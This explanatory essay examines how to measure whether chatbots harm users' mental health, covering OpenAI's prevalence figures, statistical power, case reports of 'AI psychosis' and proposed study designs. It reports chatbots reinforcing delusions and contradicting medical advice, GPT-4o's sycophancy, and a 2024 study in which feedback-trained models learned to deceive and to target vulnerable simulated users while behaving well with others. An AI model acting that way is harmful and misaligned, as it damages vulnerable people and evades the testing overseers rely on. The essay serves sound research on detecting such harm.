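OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates from actual use that about 0.07% of weekly active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Based on 800 million weekly users, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts the first group at 560,000 people and each of the others at 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added.

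OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of worrying conversations, had outside clinicians review the descriptions and searched ChatGPT traffic for matches. A match is a sign in a conversation, not a diagnosis of the user. OpenAI acknowledges that its system must accept some false positives to find enough real cases, and false positives matter a great deal when real cases are so rare.

Suppose a system catches 80% of real cases and flags 0.07% of all users. If it wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 unaffected users, the true share of affected users is about 0.05%. If it wrongly flags 6 in 10,000, the true share is only about 0.013%. That difference in error rates would be very hard to notice in testing, but it changes the estimate fourfold. The system could also miss people who never mention their symptoms to ChatGPT, which would make the true share higher.

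The 0.07% of users who show signs in a given week could be a much larger share over a year. The yearly figure would still be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, but about 3.6% if different people did each week.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show how many of these people ChatGPT had harmed, because psychosis and suicidal thoughts were common long before chatbots, and people may turn to ChatGPT because they are already unwell. To estimate an effect, researchers would need to know how often the same signs appear in similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or who use a different version. OpenAI has no conversations with people who don't use ChatGPT, so it can use its records only to compare versions.

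OpenAI also reports that, after an update, GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's own standards. This measures changes in the model's responses, not whether users recovered sooner or fewer of them became ill.

According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI says its newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. ChatGPT now has more than 900 million weekly users. If the 2025 share still applied, about 630,000 people would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week.

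### The arithmetic of rare outcomes

If 0.07% of people show signs in a given week, the chance that a random sample of n people includes none of them is 0.9993ⁿ. A sample would need about 4,300 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample the size of Kirk and colleagues' trial would have a 76% chance, and one the size of Fang and colleagues' trial would have a 50% chance.

A trial needs far more people to measure an effect than to include one case. The next table gives the number of people needed in each arm for 80% power at the 5% threshold, using the formula for yes-or-no outcomes. Its last column gives the expected number of cases in each arm when the starting rate is 0.07%.

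| Increase caused by the AI | People per arm, starting rate of 0.07% | People per arm, starting rate of 0.15% | Expected cases at 0.07%, comparison and AI arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 112,000 | 52,000 | 78 and 118 |
| Double | 34,000 | 16,000 | 24 and 47 |
| Triple | 11,200 | 5,200 | 8 and 24 |

Power depends far more on the number of cases than on the number of people. A trial with 34,000 people per arm has only about 70 cases, and the other 68,000 or so participants mainly establish how many people were at risk. At the $100 per person that Fang and colleagues paid, a trial large enough to detect a doubling would cost $6.8 million in participant payments alone.

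An absence of reported harm is also weaker evidence than it looks. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial could press a button to report harm during any conversation, and they used it only for technical problems. When a study finds no cases, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is roughly three divided by the number of people. With 1,996 people, that is 0.15%, the same as OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning. A button could also miss people who are becoming deluded, because they may not think of their conversations as harmful.

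Ethics also limits the trials. To protect people with a history of psychosis or current suicidal thoughts, researchers often exclude them, which removes many of the people most likely to be harmed. Researchers also can't assign people to a chatbot they expect to cause illness. They can randomly assign a safeguard they expect to help, but detecting a fall from 0.07% to 0.035% takes about 67,000 people per arm. That is twice as many as detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.14%, because fewer cases occur.

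### What individual cases can establish

Since late 2025, doctors have published reports on patients whose delusions involved chatbots, often under the informal label "AI psychosis". A delusion is a belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it, unlike the political attitudes in most persuasion trials, which can shift by several points in ten minutes.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Excerpts from his conversations suggest that a chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The case establishes that a chatbot can respond dangerously to someone in a manic state, but not that it started the episode, which the doctors attribute to a substance. Developers can test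 whether their own models respond in the same way.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chat log contained thousands of messages with a chatbot, starting three months before she arrived at hospital. The chatbot told her that a romantic interest returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived with delusions of grandeur, which fits the idea that the conversations contributed. But she also had a fever, confusion that came and went, and total insomnia, so an infection or lack of sleep may have played a part.

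*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose psychosis began before the reported increase in his chatbot use. When doctors diagnosed him, he already believed that online media contained coded messages for him. Six weeks into treatment, he had improved little, and his parents reported that he had become more secretive and spent most evenings alone with an AI. The illness may have led him to use the chatbot more, and the chatbot may then have made treatment harder, but a single case can't show how large either effect was.

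These cases suggest warning signs for families and doctors, such as secrecy, lost sleep and long evenings alone with a chatbot. They can't show how well such signs predict illness, because many teenagers are secretive and stay up late without becoming psychotic.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that delusions develop when a vulnerable person intensively uses a chatbot with certain faults, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily) and hallucination (inventing information). In statistical terms this is an interaction, so the same chatbot could be harmless to most people and dangerous to a few. Kirk and colleagues provide some support for one part of the mechanism. As they turned their steering vector from its coldest setting to its warmest, the model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89%. That range was wider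 than the one they used with participants, and the tests measured the model's behaviour, not people's beliefs.

Collections of cases are more informative than single ones, but they have the same basic problem. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced the beliefs of delusional users. If chatbots agree just as readily with everyone, their agreement may be harmless for most users but dangerous for delusional ones. The analysis can't show how often users become delusional, because it started with people who already were. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026), a review, identifies four recurring themes in the delusions of reported patients. Journalists and doctors may be more likely to report cases that resemble earlier ones, which would make some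 themes look more typical than they are.

Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the cases at one large medical centre were patients having their first episode of psychosis. This figure suggests particular vulnerability only if first episodes are less common among the centre's other patients with psychosis. People having a first episode also tend to be young, and young people use chatbots more for mental health advice.

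Coincidence alone would produce many cases of psychosis among chatbot users. A survey cited in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) found that 52% of Americans use chatbots weekly. If chatbots had no effect on psychosis and patients used them as much as everyone else, about half of new patients would have used one in the week before they became ill. Their delusions might well involve the chatbot, since people often build delusions around the technology of their time.

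### A simulated warning from 2024

Before most of these reports appeared, Williams and Carroll (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how training could produce a chatbot that harms only a few users. They trained language models to get positive feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

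An ordinary persuasion trial could easily miss a model that strongly affects only the 2% of users who are vulnerable, because even large effects on so few people add little to the average. A tester who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one with a vulnerable user, but might dismiss a single bad conversation as a fluke.

The users in these simulations were programs written to be vulnerable in particular ways, so the results show that a model can learn this behaviour, but not that real users train chatbots to do it. Several of the harms reported since then involved GPT-4o, which is known for agreeing too readily. According to Digital Trends, the Wall Street Journal linked extended ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. Some of these cases also involved other AI models, and the links don't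 establish that the conversations caused any of them. At least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI have alleged harm from GPT-4o. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and says GPT-5 is more than two-thirds less sycophantic.

These cases don't establish that GPT-4o agreed more with vulnerable people than with others. A model that agreed with everyone equally would also do the most damage to users with false and dangerous beliefs. Researchers could test for a difference by giving a model the same false claim from users who seem vulnerable and users who don't. If it agrees more often with those who seem vulnerable, it has learned to treat them differently.

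### Do the trials and the cases conflict?

The average effect on health can be near zero even if a few people are severely harmed, so the case reports don't contradict the trials. For the same reason, the trials are only weak evidence that AI use is safe for people like those in the case reports.

Kirk and colleagues' estimate of dependence, 23.0%, is about 150 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the two figures measure very different things, and neither is a reasonable estimate of the other. OpenAI looks for signs such as exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships or obligations, while Kirk and colleagues count anyone whose liking fell and whose wanting rose, however slightly.

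The trials compare different versions of a chatbot, so they don't show whether the patients in the case reports would have become ill without using one. Answering that question requires studies that compare similar people and include enough serious outcomes.

### Designs that could connect them

**Randomized product changes.** A company introducing a safeguard could give it to a random half of users for the first few weeks. A trial with 67,000 people per arm would involve less than 0.02% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The other half would get the safeguard soon afterwards, which makes the delay easier to justify, unless the company already has good evidence that the safeguard prevents serious harm.

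Researchers need to choose the outcome measure carefully, because a new version that changes the subject whenever someone mentions a conspiracy may reduce the number of flagged messages without making anyone less deluded. Follow-up surveys or health records, used with consent, would avoid this problem. Outside researchers would also need access to the results. Mills Rodrigo blames much of the current uncertainty on secrecy at the companies that hold the data.

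**Case-control studies** start with people who have become ill and compare their earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who haven't. They need far fewer participants when the outcome is rare. If 52% of the comparison group use chatbots weekly, a study needs about 136 patients and 136 comparison participants to detect a doubling of the odds of illness with 80% power. For a less common habit, such as daily use of AI for companionship, which 4% of Kirk and colleagues' participants reported, it needs about 630 of each.

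Since nobody assigns the chatbot use, the groups may differ in isolation, drug use or sleep. Early symptoms can also increase use before anyone notices the illness. Dated chat logs would help because researchers could count only conversations from well before the first symptoms, as far as families and doctors can date those symptoms. Memory is a poor substitute for logs because a patient's family will search the past for explanations, which a healthy person's family has no reason to do.

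**Enriched samples** contain more people at high risk. Suppose 20% of people who have recovered from psychosis would relapse during a study. A trial of a more cautious chatbot, or of help with limiting chatbot use, would need about 200 people per arm to detect a fall to 10%. Doctors could monitor participants and stop the trial if one arm did worse. Researchers could also measure how firmly people hold unusual beliefs, to detect changes before anyone relapsed.

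Such a trial would leave out people who have never been ill, and at the medical centre Dolan describes, most cases were first episodes. Researchers could instead recruit young people with mild early symptoms, but only some of them would develop psychosis, so the trial would need to be larger or longer.
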